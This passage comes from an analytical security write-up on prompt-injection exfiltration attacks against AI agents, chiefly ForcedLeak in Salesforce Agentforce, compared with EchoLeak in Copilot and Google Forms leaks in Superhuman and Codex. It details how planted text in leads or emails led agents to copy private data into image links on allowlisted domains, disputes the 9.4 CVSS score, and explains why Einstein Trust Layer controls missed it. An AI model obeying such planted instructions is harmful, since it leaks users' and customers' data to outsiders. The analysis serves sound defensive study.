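The researchers searched the approved domains for one that would forward a request. They first found an address on SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, that would fetch any address it received, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. Then they found an address on Teams, Microsoft's chat service, that did the same without an invitation. The browser sent the stolen data to Teams, which the policy allowed, and the Teams server passed it to the attacker.

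Willison describes the Teams address as an open redirect, a page that sends the browser on to another site. Ravia instead describes a server that makes the second request itself. The W3C rules apply the image check to the address a browser has been redirected to, so a redirect to the attacker's domain would have failed. The server's request did not go through the browser, so the check did not apply to it.

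According to *EchoLeak*, an academic case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported the attack to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, and the attack was published on 11 June. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers and found no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

The attack on the email application Superhuman Mail was simpler than ForcedLeak. Superhuman's policy allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. A form's creator can make a link with the answers already filled in, and opening the link submits them. Anyone with a Google account can create a form, so the attacker doesn't need to run a server or spend $5 on a domain.

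PromptArmor sent an email and claimed in its hidden text that the user had to be offered a feedback form about the search results. The user didn't have to open the email. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, the assistant copied the contents of other messages into a form link and displayed the link as an image. The browser submitted the form when it tried to load the image, and the attacker could read the messages in the form's responses.

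By convention, a browser's request for an image should only retrieve something. That offered no protection here, because Google Forms saved the data sent with the request.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features three days later and released its first patch the day after that. PromptArmor published its account on 12 January 2026. PromptArmor had also found that Superhuman's assistant could open web pages to answer questions, and that planted text could make the assistant open an address containing the user's data. The image rule did not apply to that request, so it could go to any domain. The Google Forms route worked again a few months later, against OpenAI's Codex. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* says the firm reported it in April 2026 and OpenAI has fixed it.

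A company can easily fix a lapsed domain by renewing it or deleting its entry. Open services are harder to deal with, because a company usually has a reason for approving them and loses something by removing them. It can sometimes approve just one folder on a domain. Superhuman, for example, might have allowed the parts of docs.google.com it needed and left out the forms. But under the W3C rules, the browser stops comparing folders once a request has been redirected, so a redirect from the approved folder could still lead to the forms.

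### Whether ForcedLeak is a subset of EchoLeak

After Noma's announcement, Ravia told The Hacker News that "ForcedLeak is a subset of these same EchoLeak primitives", using "primitives" to mean the individual techniques that make up an attack. In both attacks, an outsider's text reaches the model through an ordinary business channel and makes it collect data that the outsider has no right to see. The data then leaves through an image on an approved domain.

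Ravia calls the second of these an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes the model draw on trusted data without the user's explicit consent. ForcedLeak fits this definition, though not perfectly. The employee had told the agent to answer the lead's questions, but apparently didn't know that the questions included a request for other people's email addresses.

EchoLeak also had to evade a classifier, get around a filter on links, and spread its text across many topics. Noma reports no classifier or link filter, and it didn't have to spread its text because the employee asked for the lead by name. So far this supports Ravia, since a subset should contain fewer techniques.

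"Subset" is accurate only if every way around a CSP counts as the same technique, because the lapsed domain has no counterpart in the report by Ravia's team. The team got past Microsoft's policy through a service that Microsoft ran, not by buying a domain that the vendor had let expire. The two routes also need different defenses. Microsoft could have closed the Teams route without considering expired registrations, and renewing every domain would not necessarily have protected Salesforce from an attack like EchoLeak.

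The techniques the two attacks share didn't begin with EchoLeak either. Reddy and Gujral write that people largely considered prompt injection theoretical before EchoLeak, but researchers had used images to extract data from Bard and Writer in 2023. Willison thought the term "LLM scope violation" was unnecessary. Aim, like Noma, had a product to sell. It offers a guardrail against scope violations, so it benefits if ForcedLeak is another case of what it had already found.

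Ravia's prediction has proved more accurate than his classification. In his report on EchoLeak, published nearly seven weeks before Noma reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce, he warned that other AI agents could be vulnerable to similar attacks.

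## What the 9.4 severity rating measures

Noma rated ForcedLeak 9.4 out of 10, above the 9.3 that Microsoft had given EchoLeak. Both numbers come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard method for scoring a flaw based on its characteristics. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as "high" and anything from 9.0 up as "critical". Hackread reports that the rating was initially 9.1 and that an update raised it to 9.4, but doesn't explain the change.

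### A score without its inputs

A CVSS score normally comes with a "vector", a short string of letters that records the answer to each question in the scoring method, such as whether the attacker needs an account. As a condition of use, FIRST, the US non-profit that owns CVSS, requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector too, so that readers can check the result (*CVSS v4.0 User Guide*, 2023).

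Noma published the score without a vector and didn't name the CVSS version. The Hacker News and Infosecurity Magazine also give the 9.4 without a vector. *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), from Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, does the same. Their agreement adds no evidence for the score, since they were all reporting Noma's research.

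One site, Rankiteo (2025), does name a version, giving the score as 9.4 under CVSS 4.0 in its summary of an article from the technology news site The Register. But the summary looks machine-generated and dates the disclosure to September 2023, two years too early, so it is weak evidence for the version.

The CVSS version matters because version 3.1 calculates scores with a formula, so anyone can work backwards from a score, at least roughly, by trying different inputs. Version 4.0 instead sorts the answers into six groups and takes the score from a lookup table, as CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* explains. The calculation below uses version 3.1, which Microsoft used for EchoLeak. It reconstructs how Noma could have reached its numbers, but Noma may have reached them another way.

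### The CVSS 3.1 formula

A base score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much harm it does. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US standards institute, sets out the formula. Its exploitability part is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

A ForcedLeak attack works over the internet (0.85), has low complexity (0.77) and requires no account (0.85). The value for user interaction is 0.85 if the attack needs no action from a user, which gives an exploitability score of 3.887. If a user must act, that value falls to 0.62 and exploitability to 2.835.

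The impact part covers confidentiality (C, whether the attacker can read data), integrity (I, whether he can change it) and availability (A, whether he can disrupt the service). Each gets 0 for no harm, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high:

Combined harm = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

If the harm stays within the part of the system that has the flaw, the "scope" is unchanged. The scorer then multiplies the combined harm by 6.42, adds exploitability, and rounds up to one decimal place. With high confidentiality and integrity impact and no user interaction, this gives:

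- Combined harm: 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.8064
- Impact: 6.42 × 0.8064 = 5.177
- Base score: 5.177 + 3.887 = 9.064, which rounds up to 9.1

Adding a low availability impact raises the combined harm to 0.849 and the impact score to 5.451. The total is 9.338, which rounds up to 9.4.

If the scope changes, the impact is 7.52 × (harm − 0.029) − 3.25 × (harm − 0.02)^15, and the scorer multiplies the final sum by 1.08. In both cases the maximum is 10. Here are the results for the inputs in dispute:

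| Harm counted | No interaction, scope unchanged | Interaction required, scope unchanged | No interaction, scope changed | Interaction required, scope changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidentiality only | 7.5 | 6.5 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| High confidentiality, low integrity | 8.2 | 7.1 | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| High confidentiality and integrity | 9.1 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| High confidentiality and integrity, low availability | 9.4 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 9.6 |

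Both of Noma's ratings appear in the first numerical column, and they differ by one base input. Testing every combination of base inputs in version 3.1 shows only one other way to reach 9.4, which is to change which of the three harms is rated low. So if 9.4 is a 3.1 base score, Noma must have rated the attack as needing no user interaction and having a high impact on something besides confidentiality. A leak that harms only confidentiality scores at most 8.6.

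Another possible explanation is that CVSS lets scorers lower a base score when working attack code isn't widely available. A base score of 10.0 becomes 9.1 if an exploit is only theoretical and 9.4 once there is a proof of concept. That would explain the update, but publishers usually quote the base score, and Noma doesn't mention any such adjustment in its post.

### Whether a routine question counts as user interaction

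Under CVSS 3.1, an attack requires user interaction if someone other than the attacker must do something for it to work. ForcedLeak seems to meet this test, since nothing happens until an employee asks about the lead. Scorers usually mark stored cross-site scripting the same way because somebody has to open the page.

On the other hand, the employee does nothing careless. User interaction lowers a score because an attacker usually has to persuade someone to open a file or click a link, and people can learn to refuse, but a company can't train its salespeople not to ask about leads. Microsoft and NIST also scored EchoLeak as needing no interaction, although Copilot retrieved the malicious email only when an employee asked it something.

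That precedent is an imperfect match for ForcedLeak, because many different questions could trigger EchoLeak, while Noma's attack needed a question about a particular lead. "Required" is probably the better value for user interaction under CVSS 3.1, and it lowers a score based on confidentiality alone by a full point.

Tenable's *CVSSv4 is Coming* explains that the newer version, 4.0, splits required user interaction into passive and active. A routine login is passive, while deliberately disabling a security feature is active. Asking an agent about a lead is much closer to logging in.

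The "low" rating for attack complexity is also debatable. An attacker could have bought the lapsed domain in advance, since it was on sale to anyone, which supports "low". But Noma didn't publish a success rate, and a scorer could reasonably choose "high" if the attack depended on conditions outside the attacker's control. That would reduce the confidentiality-only scores from 7.5 to 5.9 and from 6.5 to 5.3.

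### Whether the attack changed data or only read it

Noma says attackers "can manipulate CRM records, establish persistent access" and possibly move into connected systems. Its co-founder Alon Tron went further in comments that Dataconomy reported, saying, "We were able to compromise the agent and tell it to do whatever." He said a compromised agent could alter CRM data, delete entire databases or help an attacker reach other corporate systems.

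Tron's argument is somewhat persuasive, because an agent that obeys a stranger's request to look something up may also obey a request to change it, if the agent has an action for doing so. The confirmation steps that Salesforce announced in August 2025 suggest that the company took this risk seriously.

The published payload contains no instruction to change anything, and without a list of the test agent's actions, outsiders can't tell whether the agent could edit or delete records. To do either, an agent needs both a suitable action and an employee with the right permissions. To "delete entire databases", it would need unusually broad actions and permissions.

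Noma's claims compare with its published evidence as follows:

| Claimed impact | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| Theft of leads' email addresses | A payload and a description of the successful result |
| Theft of other CRM data, such as sales plans and internal messages | None, though an attacker could ask a different question |
| Altering or deleting records | None; depends on the agent's actions and the employee's permissions |
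| Persistent access | None, beyond the payload remaining in the record |
| Movement into connected systems | None; depends on what the company has connected |

The high confidentiality rating in the second row is the easiest to justify, even though the test took only email addresses. An attacker who can get those could probably rewrite item 3 to ask for any other field the employee is allowed to read. Dataconomy points out that CRM notes can contain customers' birthdays, family details and meeting summaries. Andy Shoemaker, the security chief at CIQ Systems, told Dataconomy that sales data also helps attackers choose victims and write convincing messages to them, because it shows who is expecting to hear from whom.

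A high integrity rating is much harder to justify. Under the CVSS 3.1 specification, scorers should consider only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve, and Noma hasn't published a reason to be confident that an attacker could alter records. A low integrity rating is arguable, because the attacker did control part of the agent's reply by making it include an image. The low availability impact in the reconstruction is stranger, because Noma didn't report slowing or interrupting anything, and deleting a database would presumably do more than "low" harm.

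### Whether the scope changed

A flaw changes scope when it harms something that a different security authority controls. In ForcedLeak, the agent ran on Salesforce's servers, but a browser on the employee's computer sent the request that carried the data. Scorers often treat cross-site scripting as a change of scope because a flaw on the server causes harm in the browser.

The data ForcedLeak stole came from the CRM, though, where the same permissions governed both the employee and the agent. The attack did not harm the browser or run a script there, and it took no files or passwords from the employee's computer, so unchanged scope seems the better answer. The case for changed scope is stronger in EchoLeak, because Copilot draws on email, files and chats from separate products.

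FIRST dropped the scope question from CVSS 4.0, a change that Tenable expected frequent users to celebrate. According to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, scorers now rate harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems. Someone scoring ForcedLeak would still have to decide whether the CRM is part of the vulnerable system, but readers could see that decision in the vector.

### How Microsoft's flaws were scored

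Two flaws in Microsoft products are useful comparisons because their vectors are public. The first is EchoLeak, for which GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists one score from Microsoft and another from NIST. The second, CVE-2026-21520, affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists its score.

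| Flaw | Scorer | Score | User interaction | Scope | Harm counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft | 9.3 | None | Changed | High confidentiality, low integrity |
| EchoLeak | NIST | 7.5 | None | Unchanged | High confidentiality |
| Copilot Studio | Microsoft | 7.5 | None | Unchanged | High confidentiality |
| ForcedLeak | Noma | 9.4 | Not published | Not published | Not published |

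Microsoft and NIST both gave EchoLeak 3.9 for exploitability, but Microsoft scored its impact at 4.7 and NIST at 3.6. NIST's overall score is the sum of its two numbers, 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5. Microsoft rated the scope as changed, which multiplies the sum by 1.08, so its score is 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7), or 9.3 after rounding up. Changing the scope alone would have raised NIST's score to 8.6. The remaining 0.7 comes from Microsoft's rating of low integrity impact.

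Two competent organisations scored EchoLeak 1.8 points apart and put it in different severity bands, so the 0.1-point gap between EchoLeak and ForcedLeak is meaningless. One of them rated EchoLeak critical, which slightly supports Noma's critical rating for a similar attack. However, even Microsoft gave EchoLeak only a low integrity impact.

ForcedLeak would score 7.5 if it were rated the way NIST rated EchoLeak and Microsoft rated the Copilot Studio flaw. If the employee's question counted as user interaction, the score would drop to 6.5, which is "medium". Both are better estimates than 9.4 of the severity of what Noma demonstrated, though neither accounts for what a more powerful agent might have done.

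Different inputs can also produce the same score, so a score alone is a poor guide to them. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-43610* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes an earlier Copilot Studio flaw in the same words as the 2026 flaw but gives it 7.4. That score could result from data theft that involves changed scope and user interaction, or from a high-complexity attack that needs no interaction but lets the attacker both steal and alter data.

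### The missing CVE identifier

Noma's post doesn't include a CVE identifier, the public catalogue number for a security flaw, for ForcedLeak. BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation* calls the flaw "CVE-pending", while Rankiteo describes a CVE as not applicable. ForcedLeak has no known published CVE record.

Flaws in cloud services can qualify for CVE identifiers, even though the vendor fixes them centrally and customers have nothing to install. EchoLeak and the Copilot Studio flaw both have identifiers, and both records tag the product as an exclusively hosted service.

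INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64320* (2025) covers a prompt injection flaw in versions before 3.2.0 of another Agentforce product, a coding tool called the Agentforce Vibes Extension. Developers had to update the extension, whereas Salesforce fixed ForcedLeak on its own servers. That may be why the Vibes flaw received a CVE identifier and ForcedLeak apparently did not, but Salesforce hasn't given a reason.

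The pattern seems to have continued in 2026, when Capsule Security reported prompt injection flaws in Copilot Studio and Agentforce. CSO Online (2026) wrote that one flaw had received a high-severity CVE, while another, "critical" flaw reportedly did not qualify for one.

ForcedLeak has no CVE record, where outsiders could have looked for a vector and NIST could have published a second opinion, as it did for EchoLeak. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also adds its own assessment to many CVE records, including whether it knows of any exploitation. It entered "none" for both Microsoft flaws, in June 2025 and January 2026 respectively.

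### Whether anyone used the attack

There is no public evidence that anyone other than Noma used ForcedLeak. The Register asked Salesforce whether anyone had abused the flaw, and the company declined to answer. Its statement to other outlets doesn't mention exploitation.

Rankiteo nevertheless claims that Salesforce "confirmed no evidence of abuse", which conflicts with the company's refusal to answer. Rankiteo was summarising The Register, so the most likely explanation is a mistake in the summary. A company that declines to comment may have found no abuse, may not have looked for any, or may have a policy of not discussing such matters.

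The domain was on sale when Noma found it, which is weak, indirect evidence that no one had used it in an earlier attack. An earlier attacker would have had to register it after Salesforce lost it and then let it lapse again, which is possible but unlikely. Historical registration records might show whether this happened, but not whether an attacker had used one of the other approved services, such as Amazon's.

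If a company found planted instructions in an old lead, it would know that somebody had tried the attack. It would still need to find out whether an employee had asked the agent about that lead and what the reply contained.

### What a base score leaves out

FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* says the base score covers the qualities of a flaw that stay constant over time and across users' environments. Optional temporal metrics cover things that change, such as whether a fix exists, and environmental metrics adjust the score for a particular organisation. INCIBE's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* stresses that CVSS measures severity, not risk, and that organisations shouldn't rely on it alone to assess risk.

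The adjustments can be large. Microsoft's vector for the Copilot Studio flaw marks confidentiality as especially important, and that setting alone would raise the 7.5 to 9.3. A company that kept health information in its CRM could make a similar adjustment for ForcedLeak. A company that used its agent only with made-up training data could reasonably adjust the score downward.

The most important thing the score leaves out for ForcedLeak is the number of companies exposed. Noma says the flaw affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead enabled, but neither Noma nor Salesforce has said how many did. Even that number would somewhat overstate the exposure, because employees also had to use an agent to process records from the public form, and that agent had to be able to read leads. The CVSS base score excludes these factors by design. If an attack needs a particular configuration,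 the scorer assumes it is present, so the number of affected customers doesn't change the base score.

The base score also stayed the same after the fix. ThaiCERT's notice still listed it as 9.4 on 29 September, three weeks after Salesforce began enforcing Trusted URLs.

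## Why the Einstein Trust Layer did not stop it

Noma's attack succeeded on a platform that already had a set of AI security controls, the Einstein Trust Layer. In its *Agentforce Privacy FAQ*, Salesforce (2025) defines the Trust Layer as "a set of agreements, security technology, and data and privacy controls" and states that Agentforce uses it. The controls sit between Salesforce's applications and the language models they call. In *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer*, a training unit that uses the product's newer name, Salesforce assures customers that they don't have to worry about "where your data might end up".

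No known Salesforce post-mortem lists which of these controls ran during Noma's test, so the explanation for each one is an inference from Salesforce's documentation.

According to Salesforce's *Follow the Prompt Journey* and its companion unit, Salesforce's *Follow the Response Journey*, a request goes through roughly these steps:

1. **Retrieval:** the software fetches CRM data that the employee has permission to see.
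2. **Grounding:** it inserts this data into the prompt.
3. **Masking:** it replaces names, addresses and similar details with placeholders.
4. **Prompt defence:** it adds instructions telling the model how to behave.
5. **Zero data retention:** the model's provider processes the prompt under an agreement not to keep it.
6. **Toxicity scoring:** a second model checks the answer for offensive or harmful language.
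7. **Demasking:** the software puts the original details back.
8. **Audit trail:** it records the exchange.

Salesforce explains these steps with the example of Jessica, who answers customers' questions at a credit card company. She uses Service Replies, which fills in a prompt template and suggests one reply. An agent may call the model several times for one request, and it reads records partway through, so a control that works well for Jessica's single prompt may not cover everything an agent reads.

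### Retrieval and grounding

Permission-aware retrieval stops employees from using AI to read records they couldn't open directly. In Noma's test the employee was apparently allowed to see the leads, so this control would not have blocked the query. Salesforce also claims in the unit that the retrieved data "doesn't contain any private information". This can't be literally true, since the next steps in the same example mask the customer's name and address.

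Grounding is meant to prevent hallucinations by giving the model the real record, so that it is less likely to invent one. In ForcedLeak this helped the attacker, because a model without CRM data could only have made up email addresses. Grounding also routinely puts outsiders' text into prompts. In Jessica's example, the template combines the company's instructions with whatever the customer typed in the chat.

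### Masking was off for agents

Masking looks like the most relevant control against a theft of email addresses. When the product was new, Salesforce explained in *Inside the Einstein Trust Layer* (2023) that masking was needed because many companies don't want to share personal information with a third party, in this case the model's provider.

The software finds sensitive details in two ways. Pattern-based masking looks for text with a recognisable form, such as a social security number. Field-based masking uses labels administrators have given to CRM fields. Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking* gives the example of the name "Jim", which becomes `<Person_0>` in the prompt. The software changes the placeholder back to "Jim" when the answer returns.

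The Trust Layer's data masking did not apply to Agentforce agents in mid-2025. In its June 2025 privacy FAQ, Salesforce says masking is "currently disabled for Agentforce" and explains that this improves agents' performance and accuracy. Noma reported ForcedLeak the following month.

Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* says that masking slowed agents down and interfered with their planning and actions, and that many customers reported less accurate answers. If an employee asks for accounts similar to a particular customer's, for example, the agent needs to see that customer's details. According to the training unit on masking, the software may also hide the word "Amazon" from a model asked for help with the Amazon app, or mistake a ten-digit order number for a phone number.

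Other Salesforce pages give the opposite impression. *The Enterprise AI Agent Era*, from Salesforce, lists "configurable data masking" among the safeguards for agents, and *Trust Layer*, a page in Salesforce's Agentforce developer guide, also lists masking. Neither mentions the exception. *Secure Agents with the Einstein Trust Layer*, a 2026 Salesforce unit about marketing agents, describes masking as automatic. Härtfelder's *Salesforce*, a 2026 article for the German technology site heise, describes it similarly.

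The FAQ is better evidence for July 2025 because it has a date, deals specifically with Agentforce and gives a reason. Companies also rely on such documents when they assess their legal duties. Three of Salesforce's training units repeat the exception. The 2026 claims could reflect a later change, a different arrangement for marketing agents, or a general description copied without checking. Still, a customer who read only the general pages could reasonably have believed that masking protected its agent.

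### Whether masking would have stopped the attack

Suppose Salesforce had left masking on. The attack would probably have gone like this:

1. The agent queries the leads, and the Trust Layer replaces each email address with a placeholder such as `<EMAIL_0>`.
2. The model follows the planted text and copies the placeholders into the image's web address.
3. The Trust Layer restores the real email addresses in the model's answer.
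4. The employee's browser displays the answer and requests the image, with the real email addresses in the request.

*Mitigating LLM Risks Across Salesforce's Gen AI Frontiers*, a white paper by Salesforce's security team, is the source for the order of steps 3 and 4. It places demasking before the application displays the response. The order probably has to be this way, because an employee who asks for a customer's address needs to see the address and not a placeholder. Masking would then have hidden the email addresses from the model's provider, but Noma would still have received them.

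Salesforce's documentation doesn't specify whether the software also restores placeholders inside an HTML tag. If the software left web addresses unchanged, Noma would have received a list of useless placeholders.

In *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, published in June 2026, PromptArmor takes a more favourable view of masking, arguing that it prevents an agent under an attacker's influence from encoding sensitive data and adding the result to a malicious address. This is correct for encoded data. If an attacker asked for the data in Base64, a common way of rewriting text as letters and digits, the model would encode the placeholder, and the Trust Layer wouldn't recognise the result or replace it with the real data.

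But Noma's payload didn't need that kind of encoding. It instructed the model to encode only spaces, and neither an email address nor a placeholder like `<EMAIL_0>` contains any. The model might still have encoded the angle brackets, since they don't belong in a web address, and masking would then have blocked the theft by accident. An attacker who noticed this could instruct the model to copy everything exactly as written.

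Masking would also limit attacks that require the model to understand the data. For example, a model that sees only placeholders can't tell from their email addresses which leads work at banks. But it can still copy all of them, and Noma only wanted to copy the data.

Masking also works only on data it can detect. PromptArmor lists ten types that pattern-based masking can detect, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and passport numbers. The list does not include deal values or a salesperson's notes about a customer, though field-based masking could cover some of this data if an administrator had labelled the fields.

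PromptArmor recommends turning masking on but doesn't mention that Salesforce disables it for agents. If that exception still applies, a company that follows this advice will mask data in its other AI features but not in its Agentforce conversations.

### Prompt defence

Prompt defence gives the model extra instructions. Salesforce says these can help against prompt injection, and its sample instruction is not to give answers without data or another basis. That instruction would have been little use against the most damaging item in Noma's payload, because the agent had plenty of data about leads' email addresses.

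The defence also may not have covered the agent. Salesforce lists it as available in Prompt Builder, a tool for writing prompt templates, and for two methods of running those templates from other software. The list doesn't include the prompt that an agent uses to plan its next step. The agent may have used a template when it drafted the email to the lead, but Noma doesn't say so.

The white paper, which Salesforce wrote about its earlier Einstein 1 Platform, describes four related techniques. None looks well suited to ForcedLeak:

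| Technique | How it works | Likely effect on Noma's payload |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction defence | Warns the model to be careful with the text that follows | Some, if the warning also covered text from records |
| Prompt enclosure | Puts the user's input in a separate prompt from everything else | Little, because the employee's input was harmless |
| Post-prompting | Puts the user's input near the start, since models often favour the last instructions they read | Possibly harmful, because the lead's text arrives after the employee's request |
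| Length restrictions | Caps the user's input, to keep out long jailbreak prompts | None, because the payload was short and came from a record |

The last three guard against a malicious user. This makes sense for a public chatbot, where a stranger types directly to the model. In ForcedLeak, the user was a loyal employee, and the attacker's text came from the company's own database.

Salesforce's security team understood the general problem. The white paper describes a manipulated model as a "confused deputy", lists indirect prompt injection among the possible causes of harmful actions, and acknowledges that "there's no certain method to prevent such attacks" within the model itself. This is consistent with Noma's claim that the model could not reliably separate data from instructions.

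### Prompt injection detection

Unlike a defensive instruction, a detector is a separate model that reads a text and estimates how likely it is to be an attack. Salesforce was presenting this as a Trust Layer capability by 17 September 2024, when a session at Dreamforce, its annual conference, covered how to detect prompt injection. The session listing, *Enhance AI Content Safety with the Einstein Trust Layer*, doesn't include the date customers first got the feature.

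*Prompt Injection Detection*, a 2025 post from Salesforce's AI research team, explains how the researchers built the detector. They defined categories of attack, such as telling the model to play a malicious role or trying to change the system's rules, extract the hidden prompt, or obtain personal or confidential data. They trained the detector on public collections of attacks, ordinary CRM prompts and artificial examples, then repeatedly attacked it to find weaknesses.

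The detector gives each user prompt a label and a probability. According to the researchers, this "allows an intervention" before the prompt reaches an agent, a weaker claim than saying the detector blocks prompts. Salesforce's 2026 post on Salesforce Guardian, its group of additional security products, similarly refers to prompt injection "signals" that administrators can view. The 2026 unit on marketing agents goes further, saying that the Trust Layer deflects or ends a conversation when a customer attempts an injection. Both accounts could be true if other software acts on the detector's score, but Salesforce doesn't publish a threshold or say what happens in an employee's conversation.

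More important for ForcedLeak, the detector scores user prompts. The employee's request to check a lead and answer its questions should have received a very low score. To catch the attack, the detector would have had to read the lead's Description after the agent fetched it, and the research post doesn't describe such a check. Härtfelder writes that the Trust Layer also checks the model's response for injection attempts, which might have caught the unexpected image. But he was writing about the product in 2026, and he doubts these checks will work reliably in practice.

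Even a detector that scanned the Description might have missed the payload, because "What email addresses do the leads have" is an ordinary question for a salesperson to ask. The HTML with an outside address was much more suspicious, and a simple rule could have found it without judging intent.

The setting was still in beta in June 2026, according to PromptArmor, and an administrator had to turn it on. PromptArmor adds that, under the beta terms, Salesforce "appears to" train AI on customer data from companies that turn it on. In the June 2025 FAQ, Salesforce said it did not use customer data to train generative models and would require customers to opt in to any such training. These statements may be compatible, since accepting the beta terms might count as opting in, or the training might not be for a generative model. Either way, some administrators will hesitate to turn the detector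 on.

If the feature was still an optional beta almost a year after Noma's report, most companies probably didn't have it running in July 2025. Noma doesn't say whether its test account did.

### How accurate the detectors are

Salesforce hasn't published an accuracy figure for prompt injection alone. The nearest figures are in Salesforce's *SFR-Guard*, a post about the family of models that includes its injection and toxicity detectors. It reports F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe texts that the model flags:

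F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 100. Salesforce compared its models with four others:

| Model | Developer | Public tests | Salesforce's private tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Guard | Salesforce | 83.3 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 78.7 | 84.5 |
| WildGuard | AI2 and University of Washington | 80.6 | 85.5 |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 81.7 | 74 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | Meta | 71.3 | 71 |

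Each score is an average over several kinds of test. The public tests cover toxicity, bias, jailbreaking, copyright and other topics. They also include harmless questions that a crude filter would block, such as how to "force kill" a computer program. A good average could therefore include a poor result on prompt injection.

The private tests contain about 10,000 examples of CRM work, taken from Salesforce employees' use of the products and from selected customer interactions with identifying details removed. The researchers created additional unsafe examples by altering safe ones. They made some of their training data the same way, which probably helps explain why SFR-Guard leads by 7.5 points on the private tests and only 1.6 on the public ones.

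The post discusses a case similar to ForcedLeak. A programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, and a comment in one of the files contains an instruction to write a virus. So Salesforce's researchers knew that hostile text could come from an agent's surroundings, but they don't report separate results for this type of attack.

False alarms are a practical reason to score prompts rather than block them. Attacks are rare enough in normal office work that even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose a detector catches 93% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts, and a company's employees send 10,000 prompts a day, one of which contains an attack. The detector would usually catch the attack, but it would also raise about 100 false alarms a day, and blocking every flagged prompt would soon annoy the sales team.

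### Zero data retention

Zero data retention is a promise by the companies that run the models not to store Salesforce customers' data or train on it. This addresses a real concern, since a company may not want OpenAI to store its sales records.

Noma had made no such promise, and a contract with a model provider could not stop the employee's browser from sending the email addresses to Noma's server. In *LLM Data Masking*, Salesforce also announced plans to run Anthropic's Claude models inside its own security boundary, so that customer data would not have to leave it for processing. This would not have stopped ForcedLeak either, because the data escaped after the model had processed it.

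Salesforce sometimes describes its zero-retention policy too broadly. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that zero retention "means that no customer data is stored outside of Salesforce", but the FAQ limits the promise to third-party model providers.

### Toxicity scoring

Toxicity scoring was the control most likely to have been running in Noma's test. destinationCRM, a trade magazine, reported in 2025 that it was on by default for agents' responses and that customers couldn't turn it off. A version for prompts was in beta, and administrators had to turn it on.

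The SFR-Guard researchers define six categories of toxic language: hate, attacks on someone's identity, violence, physical harm, sexual content and profanity. Salesforce explains in its post on toxicity detection that language models sometimes learn such language from their training data.

The agent's reply in ForcedLeak would have contained a count of leads, the word "orange", some email addresses and an image labelled as a customer logo. None of this is toxic, so a low toxicity score would have been correct, and a better detector would have scored it even lower.

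### Cleaning the model's output

The white paper describes another control that the training units barely mention. Salesforce says it treats text from an outside model as untrusted and "sanitises" it, removing or neutralising dangerous content before an application uses the text. Salesforce says this should help prevent several attacks, including cross-site scripting and attempts to hijack an agent.

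This step was in the right place to stop ForcedLeak, because it runs after the model writes the image tag and before the browser reads it, but the tag evidently got through. Most of the attacks on the white paper's list involve running code or making requests with someone else's authority, and an ordinary image tag does neither in the usual sense. A filter written to catch scripts may have let the tag through because it correctly found no script in it.

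Salesforce could have removed all images from agents' answers or checked where each one pointed, but there is no sign that it did either for the agent Noma tested. It apparently relied on the browser's content security policy to restrict which images could load, and that policy still allowed the lapsed domain.

### The audit trail

The audit trail records activity but does not block it. Salesforce says in its 2025 transparency report that customers get a log of prompts, responses, safety scores and user feedback in Data Cloud, its service for combining a company's data. The customer controls this log.

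This could help a company find out whether anyone used ForcedLeak against it. Noma published the image's domain, so an administrator could search old responses for my-salesforce-cms.com. A match would show that an agent had written the address and which data it had put there. It would not prove that the browser loaded the image, because that request happens after the exchange the trail records. The search could also miss an attack that used a different domain on the approved list.

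Salesforce keeps its own logs of model interactions for a shorter time, up to 30 days according to the white paper, while an operations team checks them for anomalies. If that limit still applied when Noma published its findings on 25 September 2025, the logs reached back only to about 26 August, two weeks before Salesforce began enforcing Trusted URLs on 8 September, so a company without its own records would have had little to search.

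Blocking suspicious activity requires other products. Salesforce's post on Guardian describes policies that can stop an agent when it queries an unusually large set of records. Such a rule might have interrupted a request for every lead's email address. It would work best in a company whose employees rarely ask for long lists, and an attacker could avoid triggering it by asking for 20 addresses at a time.

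### Which controls failed

Retrieval, zero retention, toxicity scoring and the audit trail probably worked as intended. Salesforce designed them to deal with unauthorised employees, model providers, offensive answers and missing records respectively, and ForcedLeak involved none of these. Calling them failures would be unfair, although Salesforce invites that criticism by telling customers not to worry about where their data might end up.

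Masking was unavailable because Salesforce had decided agents worked better without it. That decision may have been reasonable, since masking was meant to protect data from model providers and probably wouldn't have protected it from Noma.

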